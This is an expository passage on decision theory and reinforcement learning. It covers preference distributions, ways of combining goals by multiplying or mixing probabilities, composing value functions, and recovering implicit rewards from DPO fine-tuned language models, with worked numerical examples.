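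Subtracting the constant makes an agent that conditions on success more short-sighted, even if the chance of stopping is the same at every step. Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1 and one step remains, whose reward of 0 becomes −3 after the subtraction. The episode stops before this step with probability 0.1, in which case nothing more can fail. Given success, the probability that it stopped is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 · exp(−3)), or 0.69. The agent therefore gives the last step a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.9. Levine's repaired model avoids this because it keeps the true probability of stopping.

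### Utilities without a limit

In the comments on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the equivalence could hold for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. For this agent, more paperclips are always better, but no string is shorter than zero bits, so a code always has a best outcome. Rohin Shah replied that a disorganized world takes more bits to describe if it has room for more paperclips, so the agent can save more bits by organizing it. For instance, describing a disorganized world might take 100 bits if it has room for 10 paperclips, and 10¹⁰¹ bits if it has room for 10¹⁰⁰.

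Wentworth's answer covers the infinite case, where we can't normalize the exponentials of the utilities if they sum to infinity. Suppose each paperclip is worth 1, β = 1 and the number of paperclips is below some cap. With a cap of 10, the code length is 0.46 nats for nine paperclips and 4.46 for five. With a cap of 100, the lengths are 90.46 and 94.46. Both grow without limit as we raise the cap, but they always differ by 4, which is the difference in utility.

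Wentworth therefore leaves out ln Z and keeps the unnormalized weights, which statisticians call an improper distribution. Ranking actions by expected log weight gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. A distribution matcher can't use these weights, however, because it needs a proper distribution to match.

Improper distributions also don't help when expected utility is infinite. Suppose an action produces 2 paperclips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number, so the total is infinite. The continuity condition requires some mixture of this action and getting no paperclips to be exactly as good as getting three for sure, but any mixture that gives the action any positive probability has infinite expected utility.

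Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids the conflict if we apply it only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Savage's version of expected utility theory also covers actions with infinitely many possible outcomes, and Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that its axioms imply that utility is bounded.

The optimality likelihood needs only an upper bound on utility, so any bounded utility function works with it. But if the list of outcomes is infinite, a bounded utility function can't be turned into a preference distribution with an ordinary softmax. If every utility is at least m, every outcome has a weight of at least exp(βm), and infinitely many such weights add up to infinity. The softmax is therefore incompatible with Savage's axioms on an infinite list, because the axioms require utility to be bounded below.

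We can resolve this by multiplying each weight by the outcome's probability under a default distribution p₀, which gives p̃(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(βu(x)). The sum is then finite whenever utility is bounded above. But we then need to know p₀ to recover the utilities. Suppose p₀ halves with each additional paperclip, and the utility of X paperclips is 1 − 2⁻ˣ, which increases with X but never reaches 1. With β = 1, p̃ falls with each additional paperclip, so someone who took its logarithm as the utility would wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes paperclips.

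### Outcomes with probability zero

If a preference distribution gives an outcome probability 0, the log of that probability is minus infinity. An agent that maximizes expected log preference will then avoid any plan with any chance of that outcome, as long as it has a plan without that risk. This absolute prohibition also violates the continuity condition, because no chance of the outcome is small enough to be worth taking.

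For example, if the robot's designer assigns collisions a preference probability of 0 and every road carries some risk of collision, all routes score minus infinity and the robot can't choose between them. If the designer assigns one in a billion instead, the log preference for a collision is −20.7. A 1% risk of collision then lowers a route's score by about 0.2, which the robot can weigh against a delay.

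An optimality likelihood of 0 has a much weaker effect. Suppose one road always gives a reward of −1, and another gives 0 with probability 0.99 and leads to a collision with probability 0.01. With β = 1, the first road succeeds with probability 0.37. If a collision has an optimality likelihood of 0, the second succeeds with probability 0.99, so an agent that conditions on success takes it. The agent treats a collision like any other failure, as it did a long delay at the drawbridge.

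### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

In practice, designers often give unwanted states a probability just above zero. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how this affects learning. Their agents started in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the opposite corner in four moves. They always knew which tile they were on but had to learn what their actions did. Six of the 256 possible plans reach the goal.

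Agents with hard preferences gave almost all the probability to one tile. Agents with soft preferences spread it over several tiles, giving less to those further away. Torresan and colleagues also varied whether the preferences were shaped, meaning that each time step had its own preferred tile along a route to the goal. They trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

All the agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft, shaped preferences, some agents still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, performance fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60% of agents reached the goal in most later episodes. Agents with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones when neither had shaping.

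Agents without shaping sometimes scored plans that miss the goal above plans that reach it. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the KL divergence. An agent that has rarely tried a plan is unsure where it leads, so its predictions are spread over many tiles. The divergence between a prediction and a peaked preference is smaller when the prediction is spread out than when it is concentrated on the wrong tile.

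As a simplified example, suppose the hard preference gives the goal a probability of 0.992 and each of the other eight tiles 0.001. A familiar plan that reaches the goal spends its first three moves on other tiles. Each of those moves adds a penalty of ln 1000, or 6.91, and the last adds almost nothing, for a total of 20.7. An unfamiliar plan that could lead anywhere adds 3.94 per move, or 15.8 in total, so it scores better.

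The entropy bonus of distribution matching causes this reversal. Scored by expected log preference, the familiar plan gets −20.7 and the unfamiliar one −24.6, so an expected-utility maximizer would choose the familiar plan, which reaches the goal. Shaping also solves the problem, because each move of that plan then lands on the preferred tile for that step and the total penalty is only about 0.03.

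Torresan and colleagues suggest soft preferences as another way to limit the effect, but whether this works depends on how soft they are. If p̃ is proportional to exp(−β · distance to the goal), then in this calculation the familiar plan scores better only when β is above 4.4.

The three kinds of preference also represent different utility functions, rather than one function at several temperatures. Hard preferences treat all tiles except the goal alike, soft ones reward getting closer to the goal, and shaped ones make a tile's value depend on the time. The experiment therefore tests the choice of goals as well as their encoding. The shaped agents settled on a single route and learned less about the rest of the grid, while the agents without shaping eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this extra knowledge might help if a route were blocked, but they didn't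 test it.

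## What happens when goals are combined by multiplying or mixing probabilities?

If an agent stores each of its goals as a probability of success, multiplying those probabilities adds the goals' utilities, so the agent looks for an option that serves both goals. Mixing the probabilities by taking a weighted average gives a utility close to the larger of the two, so the agent looks for an option that serves either goal.

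### Two rules for two goals

Let two goals have utilities u₁ and u₂ and optimality likelihoods exp(β₁u₁) and exp(β₂u₂). The logarithm of their product is

β₁u₁ + β₂u₂

For a mixture, take weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1 and a shared β. The combined utility is

(1/β) · ln [w₁ · exp(βu₁) + w₂ · exp(βu₂)]

This is never above the larger of the two utilities, and with equal weights it is at most (ln 2)/β below it.

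Suppose the delivery robot can leave a parcel on the doorstep, with a neighbour or at the depot. One goal is convenience for the customer and the other is safety from theft.

| Option | Convenience | Safety | Product | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Neighbour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Depot | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The product is the chance that both goals succeed, if their successes are independent, and it is highest for the neighbour. The mixture is the chance of success if a coin toss decides which goal counts, and it is highest for the doorstep or the depot.

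The mixture's combined utility has the same form as the certainty equivalent of an agent that conditions on success, except that the uncertainty is about which goal counts rather than which outcome will occur. Its preference for extreme options is therefore a form of risk-seeking, which weakens as β falls. Rosas and colleagues note that this formula runs from an average at small β to a maximum at large β. If we take the logarithms of the table's numbers as utilities and encode them again with a lower β, the mixture favours the neighbour once β is below about 0.60.

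Under Cooper's linear encoding, a mixture averages the utilities. So if the numbers in the table are linear in utility, adding the two utilities favours the doorstep or the depot over the neighbour.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same two rules to combine the preference distributions of a group's members into one for the group. Suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The normalized product puts all its probability on the second outcome, because each member can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability. An equal mixture gives 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, so neither member has a veto. The paper likens mixing to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member to decide alone.

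When outcomes are uncertain, we have to multiply the goals' probabilities for each outcome before averaging over outcomes. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the doorstep and the depot. Each goal then succeeds with probability 0.55, and multiplying these averages gives 0.30, which is higher than the neighbour's 0.25. But the probability that both goals succeed together is only 0.18, whichever way the coin lands. Mixtures don't have this problem because mixing is also averaging, and two averages can be taken in either order.

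### Scales and zero points

With a single goal, changing β never changes which sure option is best, but in a product each goal's β acts as its weight. If we double β for convenience alone, the products become 0.162 for the doorstep, 0.125 for the neighbour and 0.036 for the depot. The doorstep is best whenever the β for convenience is more than 1.56 times the β for safety.

Each utility function is unique only up to its own positive affine transformation, so the two functions don't determine how much safety a unit of convenience is worth, and someone has to decide.

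Mixing also requires comparing the utilities' zero points. If we subtract 1 from every safety utility, every safety likelihood shrinks to 37% of its old value. The products shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But the mixtures become 0.49, 0.34 and 0.27, and the doorstep, which had tied with the depot, is now the best option.

Normalizing preference distributions removes such constants, but it also makes the mixture depend on which outcomes are listed. Adding an unrelated outcome can raise Z by a larger factor for one goal than for the other, which changes the goals' relative weight.

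### Combining solutions instead of rewards

Training an agent from scratch for every combination of goals takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to combine agents already trained on one goal each. But each agent's value function is based on the agent acting optimally for its own goal at every later step. The optimal actions differ between goals, which makes value functions harder to combine than rewards.

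Suppose one street leads to a fork. The left branch gives a reward of 1 for the first goal and 0 for the second, and the right branch gives the reverse. Another street leads to a place with a reward of 0.75 for each goal. The combined reward is the average of the rewards for the two goals.

The first value function assigns the fork a value of 1, because an agent with only the first goal would go left. The second also assigns it 1, because an agent with only the second goal would go right. Their average is 1, so the robot heads for the fork. But the robot can take only one branch, so the fork's true value is 0.5 and the other street is better.

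### An exact rule for "or"

Mixtures of value functions can be exact. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) proved this for the agents of *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, which pay a KL penalty for departing from the default. Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost still ahead in state x, and call z(x) = exp(−v(x)) the state's desirability. If q(x) is the cost of being in the state, then

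exp(q(x)) · z(x) = E[z(x′)]

where the average runs over next states under the default behaviour. This equation is linear in z, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution.

The tasks must share the same default behaviour, the same running costs and the same set of end states. Only the final costs f may differ, and the final cost of the combined task must be

f(x) = −ln Σ wₖ · exp(−fₖ(x))

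The combined desirability is then Σ wₖzₖ(x) in every state. The best policy is a mixture of the old policies, with policy k weighted in proportion to wₖzₖ(x). A goal that the agent is close to achieving therefore has more influence than a distant one.

Todorov's preliminary example was a simulated arm with two targets. The combined controller moved the hand to one target or the other, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed it off course. Todorov also tried to cover a whole family of tasks with 40 or 70 building blocks, some of which took negative values. The desirabilities came out well, but a few near the boundary were negative. The cost there was undefined because it depends on the logarithm of the desirability, which doesn't exist for negative values.

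Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, extended the rule to agents that choose ordinary actions. If Qₖ is the soft value of an action for task k, with a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy, the value for the combined task is

Q = (1/β) · ln Σ wₖ · exp(βQₖ)

As before, only the rewards at the end states may differ, and they must combine by the same formula. The environment must also be deterministic. In a random environment, the agent takes logarithms before averaging over the next states, which breaks the linearity. An agent that conditions exactly on success would preserve the linearity, because its chance of success is a plain average, but it would still be risk-seeking.

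As β approaches infinity, the formula becomes the maximum of the Qₖ and the weights no longer affect the result. Van Niekerk and colleagues point out that blending goals in chosen proportions requires some randomness in the policy.

*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function* (2023) gives a new proof and extends the result. It starts from the fact that the gap between the optimal value function and any estimate of it is the optimal value function of another task with a different reward. An agent could therefore learn the error of a bad combination the same way it learns any other task.

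### An approximate rule for "and"

For many robot tasks, "and" is more useful than "or". A robot that either reaches its target or avoids the obstacle is not much help. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combined goals by averaging their soft value functions, which amounts to multiplying the policies and normalizing the result. They proved that

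Q_avg ≥ Q* ≥ Q_avg − C*

where Q_avg is the average, Q* is the true value for the averaged reward, and C* depends on how much the two policies disagree. At each step they measure the disagreement by a Rényi divergence, −2 · ln Σ √(π₁(a) · π₂(a)), which is zero if the policies are identical. C* is the largest discounted total of these divergences that an adversary could produce by steering the agent.

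At the fork, with β = 10 and an entropy bonus, the averaged soft value is 1.00 and the true value is 0.57. The true value is still less than the 0.75 on the other street. The divergence is 8.6, or 0.86 after dividing by β, so the bound guarantees only that the true value lies between 0.14 and 1.00.

Deterministic policies that disagree have infinite divergence, which suggests that more random policies should combine better. In practice, the bound can be too pessimistic. Haarnoja and colleagues also averaged value functions from DDPG, which uses deterministic policies, to make a simulated arm push a cylinder to a target, and the combined policy still did reasonably well.

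In a 2018 experiment, a real robot arm had to stack Lego blocks next to an obstacle. A policy trained only to stack hit the obstacle every time and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A policy trained only to avoid the obstacle never stacked the blocks. The combined policy, which used the average of the two goals' values, avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10 attempts. These two goals hardly conflict, so the averaged values were probably close to the true values for the combined goal.

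Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found the exact correction. For two equally weighted goals, the amount to subtract from Q_avg satisfies

C(s, a) = −(γ/β) · E[ln Σ √(π₁(a′) · π₂(a′)) · exp(−βC(s′, a′))]

where the sum runs over the next actions a′ and the average over next states. At the fork, the sum of the square roots is 0.0135, so without discounting C is 0.43, which lowers 1.00 to the true 0.57. The correction works in random environments and doesn't require the rewards to differ only at the end.

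Hunt and colleagues tested the correction on tasks with rewards like those at the fork: (1, 0) in one place, (0, 1) in another and (0.75, 0.75) in a third. The agents included a point that moved across a plane, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". Plain averaging failed on these tasks, while the corrected agents mostly went to the shared target. But the agent also has to learn C separately for each pair of goals, and this gets much harder when more than two goals are combined at a time.

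### Goals that are either met or not

Averaging rewards is also a poor way to express a strict "and". If meeting a goal is worth 1 and missing it 0, a state that meets only one of two goals gets 0.5, although it fails the combined task. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) gave every end state either a high or a low reward. "Or" takes the maximum of two rewards, "and" takes the minimum, and "not" swaps high and low. There are no weights to choose, because all goals share the same two rewards.

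Ordinary value functions are not enough to combine goals with "and". Suppose an agent has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares, and must now collect a blue square. If the nearest blue object is a circle and the nearest square is purple, neither value function reflects the blue square further away. To fix this, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had the agent learn a separate value for reaching each possible end state. In a deterministic environment where tasks differ only in their final rewards, the maximum of these extended value functions is exact for "or" and the minimum is exact for "and". Two base tasks were enough to solve 16 combined ones. In a world with 40 goals, the agent had to learn 7 base tasks, compared with 40 for a method that could only express "or".

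*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that even 7 is more than necessary. The best route to an end state is the same whether or not the task rewards reaching it. An agent can therefore learn two value functions, one for a task in which every end state is desired and one for a task in which none is. For any other task, it uses the first function's values for the desired end states and the second's for the rest. Combining tasks then only requires combining their lists of desired end states.

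Taking the maximum can rank actions wrongly when their results are random. Suppose one action reaches A with probability 0.8, another reaches B with probability 0.8, and a third reaches A or B with probability 0.5 each. If either place will do, the third action always succeeds. But it has only a 0.5 chance of reaching each one, so taking the maximum gives it 0.5 and the others 0.8. Mixing the success probabilities equally gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, which correctly ranks the third action first, because the chances of reaching different places add up.

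Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some random environments every possible set of desired end states requires a different action. With 16 end states there are 65,535 such sets, so no small library of solved tasks can cover them all. In a grid with 16 goals, they replaced up to half of the agent's moves with moves in a random other direction. Their method and the original algebra both performed near the optimum when few moves were replaced, and worse as more were. The original algebra's performance fell faster, perhaps because each "and", "or" and "not" passes on errors from the one before.

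### Combining language models

FlowRL's target, the normalized product of a text's reference probability and exp(βr), already combines two distributions by multiplying them. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, generalize it to any number of language models and reward models, each raised to its own power:

π(y) ∝ p₁(y)^ω₁ · p₂(y)^ω₂ · …

A power ω can be negative, which makes a reliably wrong reward model useful by reversing it. To sample from the product, Wang and colleagues draw several complete answers from the first model and choose among them with a softmax over the remaining factors.

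When models' probabilities are multiplied and normalized one word at a time, the choice of an early word doesn't account for disagreement about later words. Scoring complete answers avoids this problem. Suppose two models both start an answer with "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4. After "B", they agree on how to continue. After "A", one continues with x 90% of the time and y 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. Multiplying the models' distributions over whole answers and normalizing gives "B" a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.31 when this is done one word at a time.

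Wang and colleagues set the powers by gradient ascent on a small set of questions with known answers. In one experiment, they combined a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with an artificial reward model that was wrong at a chosen rate, and used the combination to answer multiple-choice science questions. In another, they pooled four language models to solve school maths problems. They report that calibrating the powers made the combination more robust to bad rewards and preserved its performance.

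They also calculate how much pooling models can improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If each model's log odds for the right answer are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, one model is right 84% of the time and four independent models are right 98% of the time. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models are right only 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above 92%. Multiplying probabilities counts shared evidence more than once, so adding a similar model helps little.

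When there are no right answers to calibrate against, the weights have to be set another way. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) combine separately trained scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. At each step, a small model proposes seven continuations and the system picks one. They prove that if weighted scores are just added, a goal's influence is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. At equal weights, a harmlessness score with ten times the standard deviation of the helpfulness score would have ten times the influence.

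To address this, they subtract each score's mean over the seven candidates and divide by its standard deviation. They then compare the candidates in pairs, giving less weight to uncertain scores. Over a range of weights, the system reached 0.797 on a measure of balance between the three goals, compared with 0.750 for the best of five other methods. The result applies to the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the normalization contributed.

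Normalizing makes the weights independent of the original units, but it doesn't measure how much each goal matters. With only two candidates, the normalized scores are always 1 and −1, so if one candidate is slightly more harmless and the other far more helpful, equal weights produce a tie. The rate of exchange between the goals also depends on the candidates at each step, so the system as a whole doesn't maximize one fixed weighted sum of the original scores.

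*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives the weight between a reward and a cost from a safety constraint instead of having someone tune it by hand. Any procedure that steers a model while it writes can then use the combined score. The designer specifies how much cost is acceptable instead of how much reward a unit of cost is worth.

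## What reward can be recovered from a fine-tuned language model?

If fine-tuning has reached its optimum, we can recover how much better one answer to a prompt is than another by comparing how much training changed their probabilities. This doesn't work for comparing answers to different prompts. Real training only approximates the optimum, and in tests the recovered rewards often rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than a separate reward model does.

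### The optimum

Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train it to imitate good answers. They then show people pairs of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to get high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the reference model it starts from, the last stage maximizes

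E[r(x, y)] − β' · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over the answers that π gives. By the algebra behind the Gibbs variational identity, this equals

β' · ln Z(x) − β' · KL(π ‖ π*)

with

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β')/Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β') over all possible answers. The optimum is therefore π*, which makes the divergence zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, draws a further conclusion from the same equation. If the network can't represent π* exactly, the best it can do is the model with the smallest KL divergence from π*.

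The papers in this field usually write β for the penalty's weight, but it is a temperature, the inverse of our β.

### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior. It derives this from the optimality variable of control as inference. If β' = 1 and the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then the optimality likelihood is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

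Conditioning on success made the delivery robot too optimistic about the drawbridge. A language model writing a single answer doesn't have this problem, because adding a word to a text has only one possible result. Exact conditioning and Levine's repair therefore lead to the same model. The problem can return if the model has to wait for a user's reply or a search result, because those are uncertain.

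Korbak and colleagues also note that fine-tuning can fail either because the target distribution π* is wrong or because training doesn't reach it. They argue that without the KL penalty, the target is wrong even if the reward is perfect, because the best model would produce only the texts with the highest reward.

### From probabilities back to rewards

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

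r(x, y) = β' · ln [π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β' · ln Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Suppose β' = 0.1 and a prompt has a common answer, a rare answer and a third answer with the remaining probability.

| Answer | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.041 |
| rare | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 0.110 |
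| third | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.031 |

After training, the common answer is still twice as likely as the rare one. But the rare answer has the higher implicit reward, by 0.1 · ln 2, or about 0.069, because training tripled its probability and raised the common answer's by only half. The third answer is the most likely and has the lowest reward. We therefore need both the reference model and the tuned model to recover the reward.

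### Direct preference optimization

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. Their method, known as DPO, trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
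2. Replace each reward with the implicit reward plus β' · ln Z(x).
3. Both answers are to the same prompt, so β' · ln Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. The probability becomes σ(β' · ln [π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β' · ln [π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]).
4. Adjust π to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when the implicit rewards rank the rejected answer above the preferred one.

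In the example, the implicit rewards predict that people prefer the rare answer to the common one only 51.7% of the time, even though training has doubled the ratio of the rare answer's probability to the common one's. If people preferred the rare answer 75% of the time, the difference in reward would be ln 3, or about 1.10. At β' = 0.1, training would have to multiply the ratio by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to represent that difference.

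Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When the models summarized Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

### What the probabilities leave open

Because Z(x) cancels, the training data can't determine it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same optimal model if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. A language model doesn't choose its prompts, so its behaviour can't reveal that term either. The implicit reward is the version of the reward function for which Z(x) equals 1 for every prompt.

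This makes implicit rewards misleading when we compare prompts. Suppose correct answers have a reward of 1, wrong answers have a reward of 0, and β' = 0.1. If the reference model always answers an easy prompt correctly, training changes nothing, so the correct answers have an implicit reward of 0. If it answers a hard prompt correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer there has an implicit reward of 0.46 at the optimum, and a wrong one has −0.54. A program that kept only answers with an implicit reward above 0.2 would discard every correct answer to the easy prompt. It is safer to compare differences between answers to the same prompt with differences on another prompt. On the hard prompt, the implicit rewards of right and wrong answers differ by 1, just as their true rewards do.

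As with any softmax agent, we can't determine the scale of the rewards unless we know the temperature, β'. Without it, we could infer in the example that the rare answer has a higher reward than the common one, but not whether the difference is 0.069 or 0.69.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the optimum. We can calculate log ratios at any point in training, but they always give the reward for which the model at that point would be optimal. If training has moved every log ratio only halfway to its optimal value, we would underestimate every difference in reward by half. If it has moved some a larger fraction of the way than others, we may also get the ranking wrong. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the KL penalty. Without the penalty, no β' turns log ratios into rewards, and they show only which answers training made more or less likely.

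Finally, the Bradley-Terry model may not describe people's choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, no reward function can represent their preferences, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. The model also treats disagreement and weak preference alike. If 60% of people strongly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other, the fitted difference in reward is 0.41, the same as if everyone slightly preferred the first answer and chose it 60% of the time. Disagreement is common. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which the people who compared answers agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. If everyone in the data prefers the same answer, the best fit is an infinite difference, so the number we recover depends on when training stopped.

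### Rewards for single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what each term measures. Let the state s be the text so far, the action a the next token, and s′ the text with that token added. At the optimum,

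β' · ln [π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the soft value of the text so far. It equals β' times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β') over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text, where R is the reward still to come. A token's log ratio therefore measures its own reward plus the change it makes to the prospects of the text.

Suppose an answer first names a method, A or B, and then gives a result. The reference model picks each method half the time and gets the right result 90% of the time with A and 10% of the time with B. The reward is 1 for a right result and 0 for everything else, and β' = 0.5.

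| Answer | Term for the method | Term for the result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right result | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| B, right result | −0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Both answers have the same implicit reward, as they should. The choice of method earns no reward itself, but choosing A raises the value of the partial answer and choosing B lowers it. These changes cancel when the terms for the whole answer are summed, leaving the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.72. The starting value is β' · ln Z(x), which is constant for the prompt.

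Token-level rewards are even less certain than rewards for whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 1999 finding by Andrew Ng and colleagues that adding any function of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward doesn't change the optimal policy. So we can't tell from the model whether the designer rewarded method A directly or only the result.

They also show that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. The model's logits, the scores it turns into probabilities, serve as soft action values. The calculation would therefore return a reward function even for a model never trained with rewards, so the existence of such a function is not evidence that the model has a goal.

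Rafailov and colleagues tested a model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation, they changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The log ratios changed mainly at the tokens with these errors, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This is a qualitative result from a few examples.

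The token-level formula also implies that searching for an answer that is probable under the tuned model amounts to searching for one with a high reward, after allowing for the KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 10 to 15 percentage points more often when the search kept the five most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

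Rafailov and colleagues used implicit rewards to explain why preferred answers often become less likely during DPO training. Answers sampled from the reference model have an average implicit reward of −β' · KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive and is about −0.01 in the example with the common and rare answers. This average starts at zero and falls as the model moves away from the reference. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so these answers are typical of it and their average implicit reward falls too. The implicit reward of the rejected answers can fall further, which widens the gap between the two.

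The same sums can serve as process rewards, which score the steps of a solution instead of only its final answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a step can be scored by the log probabilities of its tokens, but tests only complete answers. If only the final answer has a reward, a step's score is the change in V. With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and β' = 0.1, a step that raises the reference model's chance of success from 10% to 20% scores 0.069. A true statement that doesn't affect this chance scores 0, and a false one that raises it gets a positive score. Process rewards of this kind therefore measure how much a step helps the reference model reach a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

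### Implicit rewards as reward models

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers can train it on the same comparisons that DPO uses, so researchers have tested whether its reward or DPO's better predicts people's choices between new answers.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on three datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the same dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Across five such changes of dataset, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

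They also used each kind of reward to train a model further. In each round, they compared new answers using the reward model, then trained the language model on those comparisons with DPO. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the starting model had a 10.09% win rate against GPT-4. After two rounds, this rose to 13.86% with the explicit reward model and 11.13% with the implicit one.

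Razin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either general chat or mathematics. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | same content, reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
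| Chat | mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | different mathematics dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit reward did better than the explicit reward when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. It had most trouble when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. In a small controlled experiment by Razin and colleagues, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training data preferred four ways of agreeing to four ways of disagreeing. Both rewards ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly, preferring disagreement in nearly all of them.

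Razin and colleagues trace this to how each reward changes during training. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely, so the reward for one wording can rise while the reward for the other falls. In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, they prove that an implicit reward never does better than guessing on tokens missing from the training data.

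A language model's implicit reward can distinguish good answers from bad ones even when the model hasn't learned to write good ones, which counts against another possible explanation, that it must learn to write them first. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the language model behind it never produced a correct route. This is possible because the log ratio measures relative change. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion gives it a high implicit reward, although the model will still almost never write it.

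Training brings the model close to the optimum only for answers like those in the data, if at all. For a new paraphrase, the log ratio depends on how the network generalizes.

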